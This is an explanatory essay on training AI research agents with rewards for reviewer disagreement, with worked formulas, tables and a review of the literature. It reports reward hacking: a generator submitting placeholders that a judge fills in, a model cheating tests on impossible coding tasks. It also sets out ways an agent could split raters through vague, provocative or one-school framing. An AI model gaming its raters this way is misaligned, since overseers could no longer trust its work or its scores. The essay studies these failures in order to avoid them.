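# Controversy-seeking in AI research agents rewarded for rater disagreement

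## Why would anyone reward an AI researcher for dividing its reviewers?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes or carries out research and that its developers train on scores given to its output. When several reviewers score the same work, the usual practice is to average their scores. Critics of science funding have long complained that averages favour safe, incremental projects over new and disputed ones, and some of them want disagreement among reviewers to count in a project's favour. Applying that idea to AI would mean rewarding agents for research proposals that divide experts. Such a reward might lead to controversy-seeking, a failure in which the agent learns to write proposals that split its reviewers, or that win over a single enthusiast, without learning to do better research. For now this is a prediction, based on how this kind of training works and on what happened in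 similar systems.

### How ratings train an agent

The training runs in a loop. The agent receives a topic and writes several proposals. A panel of raters, who may be human experts or models standing in for them, scores each one. A fixed rule turns each proposal's score profile, the full list of scores from the panel, into a single number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the choices behind better-rewarded proposals more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule for producing outputs. If one rater writes three pages on why a proposal is brilliant and another writes three pages on why it is confused, their comments can affect the policy only through the reward.

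Human experts cannot score outputs fast enough for this loop. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used up to roughly 100,000 scored samples to train models directly on a strong scorer. Developers therefore often train a reward model to stand in for the raters by predicting their scores. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD students and three language models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. A small policy then wrote eight ideas for each research request and learned from how the reward model scored each idea relative to the other seven.

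Averages are used when several people have judged the same work. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for reward models partly from conference reviews. It pairs an accepted paper with a rejected one and keeps the pair only if their average review scores differ by at least 0.5, regardless of how much each paper's reviewers disagreed.

Under any reward rule, an agent may find ways to raise the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted it to measure, which is called reward hacking. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that arose while training a generator of research ideas. The judge, a language model, saw a research question and the abstract of a published paper that answered it, and gave a reward when the generated idea matched the abstract. The generator began to submit placeholders such as "... the answer part ...".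 The judge supplied the missing answer in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave the reward. In other runs, the generator drifted towards ideas that were very long, or vague and generic.

Ye and Benton saw a less dramatic version of this when they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment of an alignment project, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for a human expert. When a weaker model scored the plans during training, the expert's ratings rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at the last checkpoint before the decline, training on the weaker model's scores had produced only 39 percent of the improvement that training on the expert's scores could produce.

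### Why alignment research leans on expert opinion

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, depends heavily on ratings. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

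Some alignment work has clear measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, and used public benchmarks to determine which methods worked, without needing a panel's approval. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But benchmarks cover only the failures that people already know how to measure. Researchers ultimately want to know whether a capable model would act against human wishes once it has real power to do harm, and they cannot safely give it that power to find out. They instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case.

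That judgement is fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an even harder kind of fuzzy task, one on which human judgement is systematically flawed. As an example of such flaws, they cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might first discover an error by deploying a dangerous system.

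Experts in the field disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the judgements they made with strong confidence. Even then, the estimated agreement between humans on the 92 remaining pairs was 77 percent, where chance would give 50. The model Fable 5 agreed with the human preference on 60 percent of the pairs, which is a bad sign for training runs that use a model as the rater.

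Training on such opinions also creates what Bowkis and colleagues call optimisation pressure. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so training removes those, but it leaves the ones they overlook and even rewards errors that make a proposal look more convincing. The remaining errors therefore tend to be ones that reviewers miss, and a clean review becomes weaker evidence of sound work than it was before training. Bowkis and colleagues argue for this effect but did not measure it. They cite early signs, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors easily. The argument applies to any reward built from approval, so rewarding an agent for its average score is also risky.

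### The case for paying for disagreement

Suppose four raters score two proposals from 1 to 9, where 9 is the best. The variance in the table is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Variance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Divisive | 9, 8, 5, 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9 |

The safe proposal has the higher average, although no rater was excited by it and two thought the divisive one was excellent. If the most hostile rater had given the divisive proposal a 5, it would have averaged 6.75 and come first.

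Linton (2016), in *Improving the Peer review process*, argued that funders who look only at the mean score discard information. In a later plain-language account, he gives an example from cancer research, where one school holds that tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels and another that they form vessel-like channels of their own. On a panel balanced between the schools, each side marks down the other's proposals. Under averaging, neither set gets funded, and the money goes to work that nobody objects to rather than to the dispute most worth settling.

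Linton's remedy comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a stock later at a fixed price. Wide swings in the stock's price make the option more valuable, because the holder benefits fully from gains but can let the option lapse if the stock does badly. Research can work the same way if a funder may stop after a first stage. For example, a project with equal chances of being worth 9 or 3 has the same average value as one that is certain to be worth 6. If finishing either one costs 5, the funder completes the uncertain project only when it proves to be worth 9, for an expected gain of half of 4, or 2, compared with 1 for the certain project. Linton proposed entering reviewers' scores into the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options, and using the standard deviation of the scores as the volatility. Projects with the most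 disagreement should then sometimes win despite lower average scores.

This argument is weakest in its use of the word "volatility", which in finance describes how much a price moves. Reviewers' scores are opinions about a project, and their spread matches the spread of its possible outcomes only if the reviewers disagree because the outcome is uncertain. A reviewer who misread the method also widens the spread of scores but adds no upside to the project.

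In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) put this question to working scientists who had won grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ranks applications mainly by average score. In the main experiment, 313 of them ranked sets of four projects by funding priority. The projects' titles and abstracts were real, but the economists generated the thirty reviewer scores beside each project and assigned them at random, so that differences in project quality could not explain any effect of the scores.

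The scientists preferred projects with high average scores and, at a given average, those with more disagreement among reviewers. A one-standard-deviation rise in the average raised a project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in variance raised it by 1.8. Carson and colleagues conclude that the scientists would accept a mean 0.1 points lower for one more unit of variance. But that figure is the ratio of two regression coefficients estimated in standard deviations, so it is safer to say that variance mattered about a tenth as much as the mean.

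The preference for projects that divide reviewers is small, but it could change funding decisions. Applied to four sets of project scores, it would have reversed about 5 percent of funding choices, or about 10 percent using the preferences of scientists close to the project's field. These specialists liked disagreement more than outsiders did, which is evidence against the idea that it appeals only to people who don't understand the proposal. In a second experiment, with 250 other scientists, the preference weakened when funding shrank. When told to drop one project from a portfolio, they tended to drop one with high variance.

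Two results give less support to the boldest reforms. After accounting for variance, the scientists showed no extra preference for two-peaked scores, where one camp rates a project high and another rates it low. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error larger than the whole effect of variance, so a moderate preference for or against such splits remains possible. The scientists also gave low and high scores roughly equal weight, which undercuts the claim that hostile reviews have a disproportionate influence on their judgement. The experiment recorded only preferences. Carson and colleagues could not address whether disputed projects go on to produce better science, because NIH does not release individual reviewers' scores.

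The argument applies fairly well to AI agents. A laboratory that can generate proposals cheaply and discard most of them resembles Linton's option holder more closely than a grant agency does, because it loses little on the bad ones and needs only a few to be very good. Training an agent on average ratings encourages it to remove whatever might annoy one rater in five. If expert opinion in alignment is systematically flawed, as Bowkis and colleagues hold, the average reflects any flaw that most raters share, while a lone enthusiast may have seen something the rest missed.

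There are two simple ways to write this into a reward. A variance bonus is the mean score plus a weight times the variance or standard deviation of the scores. With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, the divisive proposal in the table earns 6.75 and the safe one about 6.53, which reverses their ranking by mean score. A champion maximum is the highest score that any single rater gives, which is 9 for the divisive proposal and 7 for the safe one. Some foundations have tried a similar rule in grant-making, the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer secure funding for an application over the objections of the others.

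### From choosing proposals to training on them

All of this concerns proposals written before anyone measured disagreement about them. A human applicant normally writes to please the whole panel, so a split panel is a clue that the idea is unusual. An agent in training writes for the reward, because each update makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A contested proposal, meaning a clear one on whose merit informed raters differ for reasons they can state, would raise the spread of scores. So would a method section that two raters read in different ways, or a provocative claim, and either may be far easier to produce than a new idea. The reward is the same in every case. Once an agent has learned these easier ways to split a panel, a split no longer suggests originality, and a rule that helped a funder to choose may fail on proposals optimised against it. Human reviewers have already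 manipulated scores. Carson and colleagues cite an account of NIH reviewers who inflated the scores of projects they liked and lowered those of competing projects.

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 and a brief search of the wider web found no study that trained a research agent on a variance bonus or a champion maximum. The searches were not exhaustive and barely covered the forums where alignment researchers post informal results.

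The nearest case is the work of Gu and colleagues, who trained each policy to suit one rater's taste. Each of the three language-model raters compared ideas from its own policy with ideas from the policies trained for the other two, and preferred its own policy in every pairing. In one pairing, the other policy won only 1 of 30 comparisons. So a policy can learn to please a particular rater. But Gu and colleagues did not reward the highest score from a panel, which would let the policy pick whichever rater was easiest to excite. Other research agents learn from a single scorer, as in Ye and Benton's experiments, or from a signal that involves no panel. For example, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes an idea generator whose reward comes from a judge trained on citation counts.

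When developers of language models use several judges, their published designs tend to discount or penalise disagreement rather than reward it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes that when two judges strongly disagree about an output, training should replace that output's reward with its group's average reward, so that the output doesn't influence the update. *EvoLM* (2026) compares five ways of combining a panel of five judges. One of these methods penalises disagreement, and none rewards it.

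## What exactly does a reward for disagreement pay for?

A variance bonus and a champion maximum can both rank a divisive proposal above one with a higher average rating. The variance bonus can increase when a rater who dislikes a proposal rates it even lower, whereas the champion maximum depends only on the highest rating. These effects follow from the arithmetic, so they hold however expert and honest the raters are.

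### Three formulas and four panels

Suppose k raters score a proposal. Let μ be the mean of their scores, σ² the variance and σ the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The possible rewards are:

- variance bonus: μ + λσ²
- standard-deviation bonus: μ + λσ
- champion maximum: the highest of the k scores

The developer chooses the weight λ (lambda), and setting it to zero leaves only the plain average in both cases. The same λ has a different effect in each bonus because the standard deviation is in points on the scale and the variance is in squared points. Doubling every score would double the mean and the standard deviation but quadruple the variance.

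The table shows four panels of ten raters who score from 1 to 9, with 9 the best.

| Panel | Scores | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unanimous) | ten 7s | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B (split) | five 9s, five 1s | 5 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| C (lone champion) | one 9, nine 3s | 3.6 | 3.24 | 1.8 | 9 |
| D (contested) | four 9s, six 5s | 6.6 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 9 |

In panel D, four raters think the proposal is excellent and six think it is middling. It represents the kind of contested proposal that critics of averaging want to rescue. Averaging ranks A first, followed by D, B and C. The champion maximum gives B, C and D a score of 9 each and ranks A last.

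With a bonus, the order depends on λ. Panel D overtakes A when 6.6 + 3.84λ > 7, or when λ is above 0.4/3.84, about 0.104. The same calculation gives the other thresholds.

| Change in the ranking | λ on the variance | λ on the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| D overtakes A | 0.104 | 0.20 |
| B overtakes A | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| B overtakes D | 0.132 | 0.78 |
| C overtakes A | 1.05 | 1.89 |

With a variance bonus, the contested proposal comes first only if the bonus weight is between 0.104 and 0.132. Below that range, the proposal with the unanimous panel comes first, and above it, the one with the split panel does. With a standard-deviation bonus, the range is 0.20 to 0.78. The variance range is narrower because variance is the square of standard deviation. B's standard deviation is about twice D's, but its variance is more than four times as large.

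Carson and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.1 for working scientists, which is just below the narrow range and gives D 6.98 against 7 for A. The same weight can change the ranking when averages are closer. They describe one project with a mean of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5, and another with a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3. The second has the higher mean, but with a weight of 0.1 the first earns 7.25 and the second 6.73.

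### When a lower score earns more

If one rater lowers a score slightly, the mean falls, which reduces the reward. If the score was already below the mean, the variance also rises, which increases the reward. Under a variance bonus, a small change in a score s changes the reward by (1 + 2λ(s − μ))/k times that change. This factor is negative when s is more than 1/(2λ) points below the mean, so lowering the score further raises the reward. That threshold is five points when λ is 0.1 and two and a half points when λ is 0.2.

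A large drop in one rater's score can raise the reward even if that score starts closer to the mean. With λ at 0.2, the reward for panel D is 7.37. If one of the six lukewarm raters comes to hate the proposal and gives it a 1 instead of a 5, the mean falls to 6.2, the variance rises to 6.56, and the reward rises to 7.51. The champion maximum stays at 9.

An even clearer case compares the split panel with a panel of five 9s and five 5s. Five raters score the two proposals equally, and the other five score the split panel's proposal four points lower. Yet with a variance bonus, that proposal receives the higher reward once λ exceeds one sixth.

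In the 1960s, the economist Karl Borch raised a version of this problem in finance when he attacked judging investments only by the mean and variance of their returns. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates his objection with two lottery tickets. Each has an even chance of losing 5, but the first otherwise pays 25 and the second 45. The second has a higher mean and a higher variance, so an investor who dislikes variance could judge the two equally good by those figures alone, although the second is plainly better. That investor penalizes the second ticket for its bigger prize. A bonus for variance in ratings makes the reverse mistake, because it rewards a proposal when the raters who dislike it do so more strongly.

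Johnstone and Lindley think Borch went too far in concluding that mean-variance rules make no sense. The example shows that such a rule fails for some pairs of investments, but it may still work well for a restricted class. By the same reasoning, a variance bonus may do no harm when it ranks ordinary grant applications, whose scores rarely stray far from the mean, but a policy may move outside that range during training.

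Mathematicians call a summary of a set of numbers monotone if raising some of the numbers never lowers the summary. The mean and the maximum are monotone, but *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) notes that the variance is not. A reward that adds a variance bonus to the mean can still be monotone if the bonus's weight, λ, is small enough. With ten raters on this scale, a score can lie at most 7.2 points below the mean (nine 9s and one 1), so lowering a score never raises the reward if λ is below about 0.07. But D, the contested proposal, needs a λ of 0.104 to overtake A. At that weight, lowering a score would raise the reward on some other panel.

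The standard-deviation bonus can avoid this problem, but only for a narrow range of λ. Lowering a rater's score raises the reward when that score is more than 1/λ standard deviations below the mean. Among ten scores, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a lower score never raises the reward if λ is at most one third. With λ between 0.20 and 0.33, the reward ranks D above A and still falls whenever any rater's score falls. For k raters, the upper limit is 1/√(k − 1), which is 0.10 for a hundred raters.

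Carson and colleagues found that scientists' likelihood of selecting a project rose steadily with each of its individual scores, so a worse review never helped it. A heavily weighted variance bonus departs from this preference, which was supposed to justify it, because it can raise a project's reward when one of its reviews gets worse.

### The best panel on a bounded scale

Real scales have a lowest score m and a highest score M, which limits how much spread can be rewarded. For any score s, the product (M − s)(s − m) is never negative. Its average over a panel with mean μ and variance σ² is (M − μ)(μ − m) − σ², so the variance can never exceed (M − μ)(μ − m). It reaches that limit only when every rater gives either m or M. On the 1 to 9 scale, a panel with a mean of 8.5 cannot have a variance above 3.75, while a panel with a mean of 5 can reach 16.

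The best result an honest researcher could hope for is ten 9s, but dissent can raise the reward further if λ is large enough. The highest possible reward at a given mean μ is μ + λ(9 − μ)(μ − 1). If the mean slips slightly below 9, the reward loses that amount and gains up to about 8λ times as much from the variance bonus. Dissent can therefore raise the reward once λ exceeds 0.125, which is one divided by the range of the scale. With ten raters the threshold is 0.139, because the share who dissent can't be smaller than one in ten.

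Beyond the threshold, the reward is highest when the mean rating is 5 + 1/(2λ). With λ at 0.2 this is 7.5, which needs about four raters in five to give a 9 and the rest to give a 1. A panel of eight 9s and two 1s earns 9.45, compared with 9 for a unanimous panel of 9s. A policy whose proposal convinced all ten raters would therefore earn more if two of them changed their rating to 1. The critics of averaging wanted to stop a few hostile reviewers from blocking a good idea, but this reward also penalises the idea for persuading them. As λ grows, the best mean falls towards 5 and the best panel approaches an even split between 9s and 1s.

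With a standard-deviation bonus, the panel that maximizes the reward includes some dissent at any positive λ, provided the panel is large enough. If a small share x of a unanimous panel switches from 9 to 1, the mean falls in proportion to x, but the standard deviation rises roughly in proportion to the square root of x, which is much larger when x is small. The best panel still has little dissent, with about one hostile rater in a hundred when λ is 0.2 and one in nineteen when λ is 0.5. On a ten-person panel, one dissenter raises the reward only if λ exceeds one third, and below that limit dislike never raises it.

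No policy can control raters this finely, so these panels show directions in which a policy might move rather than predict its results. They matter most for a policy that is already doing well. A policy whose proposals average 4 can raise a variance bonus by improving them or by dividing the panel, and a developer cannot tell from the formula alone which is easier.

### The spread bonus inside a maximum

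The champion maximum has no λ, but it contains a bonus for spread all the same. Suppose the ratings are independent draws from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The highest of them will on average be μ + c_kσ, where c_k is the expected highest of k draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which for the highest draw becomes

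c_k = k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The formula multiplies the density of one draw at x by the chance that the other k − 1 draws all fall below x. The factor k is there because any of the k draws could be the highest.

The exact value for three raters is 0.85, according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.16 for five raters, 1.54 for ten and 2.04 for thirty. On average, the highest score from ten raters therefore works like a standard-deviation bonus with a weight of 1.54, about twice the weight at which the split panel overtook the contested one. A policy could gain a point of expected reward by raising the mean by one point or the standard deviation by 0.65.

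The hidden weight also grows with the number of raters. Going from three raters to ten raises the expected maximum by 0.69 standard deviations for the same proposal. Adding raters to an average makes it less noisy but doesn't change its expected value.

These rewards also increase with spread that doesn't come from differences of opinion. Suppose all ten raters think a proposal deserves a 6, but each one's score would vary with a standard deviation of 1 if they scored it again. This rater noise raises the expected maximum from 6 to 7.54. It also increases a variance bonus, because the variance of the scores is roughly the variance of the raters' settled opinions plus the variance of the noise. A proposal that raters score inconsistently therefore earns some of the bonus intended for disagreement.

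Small panels also give unreliable estimates of variance. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) put the typical error in a variance estimated from five normal draws at about 71 percent of the true value, and their formula gives 47 percent for ten. With panels of that size, a variance bonus would train the policy on a great deal of chance variation as well as real disagreement.

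The bell curve is only an approximation for scores on a bounded scale. For the split panel, it would give a maximum of 5 + 1.54 × 4, or 11.2, when the actual maximum is 9. It also obscures how the champion maximum differs from an explicit bonus. Widening a bell curve stretches both ends, but only the upper end moves the maximum. If the nine unimpressed raters in panel C changed their 3s to 1s, the reward would stay at 9. It would also stay at 9 if they changed them to 9s, so the policy gains nothing by convincing anyone else once one rater has given the top mark.

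### One family of optimistic rewards

The two rewards are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Hahami and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models on people's judgements. They ask what single number the training should use when the reward model is unsure and gives a range of possible rewards r. One of their answers is the optimistic reward

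β log E[exp(r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards and β is a positive number. In ordinary RLHF, β sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. To derive the formula, Hahami and colleagues treat exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that an output is optimal. They average this probability over the uncertainty, and the logarithm converts the result back to a reward. The exponential curve climbs ever more steeply, so a high possible reward adds more than an equally distant low one takes away. The result is never below the mean.

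The formula works equally well with a panel's scores in place of the reward model's range, although the spread then has a different source. Hahami and colleagues have in mind a scorer unsure of the right answer, and a panel may contain ten experts who are each quite sure. With that substitution, the optimistic reward expands into

μ + σ²/(2β) + further terms,

where the further terms depend on the lopsidedness and the tails of the scores and become negligible when β is large. To this approximation, the reward is a variance bonus with λ equal to 1/(2β). If the scores follow a bell curve, the further terms vanish and the match is exact.

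As β falls towards zero, the reward approaches the highest rater's score, the champion maximum. The average of k exponentials is at most the largest of them and at least the largest divided by k. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β shows that the reward is at most β log k below the highest score. For ten raters this gap is at most 2.3β, so it disappears as β shrinks. As β grows very large, the reward approaches the plain mean.

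A developer can therefore move from averaging to the champion maximum by changing one parameter. On the four panels, as β falls, D overtakes A at 4.93, B overtakes A at 3.28, B overtakes D at 2.49, and the lone-champion panel C overtakes A at 0.87. The contested proposal comes first for λ from about 0.10 to 0.20, a range more than three times as wide as with the plain variance bonus.

The exact formula also never rewards dislike, because lowering a score always lowers its exponential. The reward can rise with dislike only when a developer keeps the variance term and drops the terms after it. This approximation can exceed the rating scale. With β at 1, the split panel's reward is 13 with the variance bonus but 8.31 with the exact formula, which can never exceed the highest score.

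A summary is additive if the summary of a sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their summaries. Mu and colleagues proved that every summary that is both monotone and additive is either a member of the exponential family, which runs from the minimum through the mean to the maximum, or a weighted average of its members. A developer who doesn't need additivity has more options, such as the median, which is monotone but not additive.

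To protect against reward hacking, Hahami and colleagues propose reversing the signs in the optimistic reward, which gives −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. This is approximately the mean score minus σ²/(2β), and it approaches the lowest score as β falls. It penalizes disagreement because, when scorers disagree about an output, one of them may have made a mistake that the policy is exploiting. Several groups have trained language models with penalties of this kind. A reward for disagreement turns the penalty into a bonus, on the assumption that the same spread in scores indicates a promising proposal rather than an error by the scorers.

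Good evidence supports a different kind of optimism, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same exponential formula to train models on mathematics problems, but applied it across a model's own attempts at a problem. Ordinary training tends to make a model repeat the solutions it already produces most often. In a toy version with a hundred options, a policy that started near an option with a reward of 0.6 stayed there when it maximised its average reward, while sufficiently optimistic policies found the best option, which had a reward of 1. In training runs with five language models, the optimistic method raised the chance that at least one of several answers was correct, and kept or improved the accuracy of single answers.

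In those experiments a checker determined whether each answer was right, so the best of many attempts was a good one. A champion maximum instead takes the most favourable opinion of a single attempt. Adding raters can raise that maximum but, unlike making more attempts, it cannot produce a better proposal.

### What contest theory adds

Economists have studied a similar trade of quality for spread in contests where only the top result wins. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, modelled a tournament in which competitors choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. Effort raises their average output, and risk widens its spread. In the model's only equilibrium, they take excessive risks and make little effort. *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (2025) explains the mechanism for two rational players. The more luck decides the winner,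 the less a difference in effort matters, so both players take more risk to let themselves work less.

The outcome depends on how the prize is awarded and what the players believe. Hvide found that giving the top prize to the most moderate output could sustain high effort and low risk. Overconfident players may also take less risk than rational ones, because each believes he is the favourite and does not want to leave the result to chance.

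*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) warns that winner-take-all prizes in forecasting contests can encourage competitors to take big risks instead of reporting their beliefs. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin et al., 2025) gives an example in which all the experts expect a value near zero, but the actual outcome usually falls far to one side or the other. An expert who reports a number just beyond everyone else's on one side will be the closest whenever the outcome falls on that side, which is nearly half the time. Such a report can raise the expert's chance of winning even though it lowers their expected score.

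Exaggeration of this kind can help the person running the contest. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) analyses a contest in which each forecaster has some shared and some private information. Competing forecasters exaggerate the private part, which makes the average of their forecasts more accurate than the average of honest ones. But the benefit appears only when somebody averages the forecasts, and a laboratory that acts on one highly rated proposal at a time does no averaging.

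These models describe people who dislike effort and want to win, which doesn't describe a policy in training. Many training methods also compare each output with its group's average, which puts less weight on the top score than a single prize does. But when only the top result counts, extra spread can still substitute for extra quality. A developer who combines a champion maximum with a contest would select the top result twice, first among raters and then among proposals. Suppose ten equally good proposals each go to three raters, and the developer trains only on the proposal with the highest single score. If all the ratings are independent draws from the same bell curve, the winning score is the highest of thirty and averages 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, even though the winning proposal is no better than the other nine.

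### Why no formula can recognise an insight

Some formulas avoid particular faults, such as rewarding dislike. But no formula can fully avoid rewarding hollow proposals along with contested ones, even if it counts the enthusiastic raters or measures how lopsided the scores are.

If an insightful proposal and a hollow one both receive four 9s and six 5s, any rule that calculates rewards from score profiles alone will give them the same reward. This is true of the mean, the variance bonus and the champion maximum, and would be true of a neural network trained to calculate rewards from them.

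The result also holds when scores vary from one panel to the next. If two proposals have the same probability of receiving each possible profile, they have the same expected reward under every rule, and a training algorithm that learns only from the reward will on average reinforce both equally. If the probabilities overlap by 95 percent, the expected rewards can differ by at most 5 percent of the gap between the rule's lowest and highest possible rewards. To separate the proposals more reliably, the developer needs information beyond the scores, such as the raters' reasons or the result of the experiment.

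The proof assumes that a hollow proposal with the right profile exists, and only experiments can show whether a policy can write one. The proof also applies to averaging, because a sufficiently persuasive proposal can fool enough raters to raise the mean. The rewards differ in how many people such a proposal has to fool. To match the unanimous panel's 7 under averaging, it needs a total of 70 points from ten raters. With a variance bonus and λ at 0.2, four 9s and six 1s are enough, although the mean is 4.2. Under the champion maximum, one 8 is enough to score higher than a proposal that all ten raters gave a 7.

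Suppose a hollow proposal has a one in ten chance of delighting each rater, independently of the others, and any rater who isn't delighted scores it 3. Its expected average is 3.6, so averaging would give a policy little reason to produce more proposals like it. But the chance that it delights at least one rater is 65 percent on a panel of ten, compared with 27 percent on a panel of three. Under a champion maximum, the larger panel therefore makes the hollow proposal more likely to earn the top reward.

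## How could an agent divide its raters without having an insight?

An agent can divide its raters by changing how it writes up an experiment without changing the experiment. It can word the proposal so vaguely that raters score different readings of it, or attack an assumption that some of them hold strongly. It can also write for one school of thought or one person on the panel, or make the text so obscure or long that the scores become erratic. These are predictions about research agents. The available evidence comes mostly from human writing, and it supports some of the predictions better than others.

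### One experiment in four versions

An interpretability probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Suppose an agent proposes a modest test of whether such a probe detects deception. Researchers would tell a language model to lie in some answers and be honest in others, and train the probe on those answers. They would then test the probe on a game that the model can win by misleading another player. The probe succeeds if it detects the lies more accurately than a classifier given only the model's words.

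The agent could introduce this experiment in four ways:

- **Plain:** "We test whether a probe trained on instructed lies also detects lies told to win a game, and whether it beats a classifier that reads only the text."
- **Vague:** "We investigate whether a model's internal representations can reveal its true intentions."
- **Provocative:** "Behavioural safety testing is worthless against a deceptive model. Only the internals can be trusted."
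- **One-school:** "We test whether a single linear direction encodes deception and transfers out of distribution."

The one-school version is for researchers who think models store concepts as directions in their internal activity. It puts the comparison with the text classifier in an appendix.

The scores below come from a hypothetical panel of ten raters using the 1 to 9 scale. The variance bonus has a weight of 0.2, and the standard-deviation bonus has a weight of 0.3.

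| Version | Invented scores | Mean | Variance bonus | Standard-deviation bonus | Champion maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | two 7s, six 6s, two 5s | 6.0 | 6.08 | 6.19 | 7 |
| Vague | four 8s, two 6s, four 3s | 5.6 | 6.61 | 6.27 | 8 |
| Provocative | four 9s, two 6s, four 2s | 5.6 | 7.57 | 6.54 | 9 |
| One-school | two 9s, eight 4s | 5.0 | 5.80 | 5.60 | 9 |

Averaging ranks the plain version first. Both bonuses rank the provocative version first and the vague one second, and the champion maximum ranks every rewrite above the plain version. The standard-deviation bonus ranks the provocative and vague versions above the plain one even at a weight of 0.3, which is too low for a rater's dislike to raise the reward on a panel of ten. The one-school version loses under both bonuses because two enthusiasts don't make up for eight bored raters, but it ties for first under the champion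 maximum.

### Ambiguity

In the vague version, one rater may think "true intentions" means a general lie detector and give the proposal an 8, while another may think it means one more probe trained on instructed lies and give it a 3. They could have the same standards, because they are scoring different proposals. Goldberg and Singell (2024), in *The Sociology of Interpretation*, distinguish what people take a thing to be from their attitude towards it. They add that people can share an attitude while interpreting a thing differently, so two readings of a proposal need not produce two scores.

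Human scientists have reasons to write ambiguously. Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino argue in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* (2023) that readers fill the gaps in an ambiguous claim with their own beliefs, which makes the claim look better supported than it is. Clear writing also exposes flaws. A panel may criticise the planned sample size in one grant proposal and approve another that doesn't state one.

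Both effects would raise scores generally, so an agent could also benefit from them under plain averaging. Ambiguity divides a panel only when raters interpret the same text differently, which does happen with research questions. Frankenhuis and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a project in which many teams analysed the same question. Their results seem to have varied partly because the question was underspecified and the teams answered different versions of it.

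The best-known large study of ambiguity in scientific writing is by the sociologists McMahan and Evans, who examined about 1.1 million abstracts in 2018. They estimated how many meanings each word could have in its context, then mapped the papers that later cited each article. According to reading notes by Chan (2021), greater ambiguity in an abstract was associated with slightly lower modularity, meaning that the papers citing it split a little less cleanly into separate clusters. McMahan and Evans treat connections among the citing papers as a sign that scholars are engaging with one another. The effect of ambiguity was roughly a tenth the size of the effects of the number of disciplines involved and of how fragmented the subject already was.

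Manian (2021), in *Microfoundations and measurement for ambiguity in communication with application to social networks*, criticises McMahan and Evans for modelling ambiguity as noise or as something optional, when it is common and varies by degree. Sterner (2022), in *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language*, cites their study as evidence that ambiguity can help different groups work together, but argues that its value depends on how much context readers share. McMahan and Evans's study has a more basic limit when applied to a reward based on disagreement, because it shows slightly more conversation around ambiguous work, and conversation can grow without anyone's opinion of the work becoming more extreme.

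More direct evidence suggests that vague writing would not divide raters this way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measured the ambiguity of policy statements by asking simulated raters whether each statement permitted or prohibited particular cases. It compared the results with an earlier British experiment in which people rated their agreement with statements written to express common ground. As ambiguity increased, fewer people strongly agreed, more people slightly agreed or were neutral, and the share who disagreed barely changed. If raters of research reacted like this, the vague version would get 5s and 6s instead of 8s and 3s, and would earn less than the plain version under all the rewards in the table.

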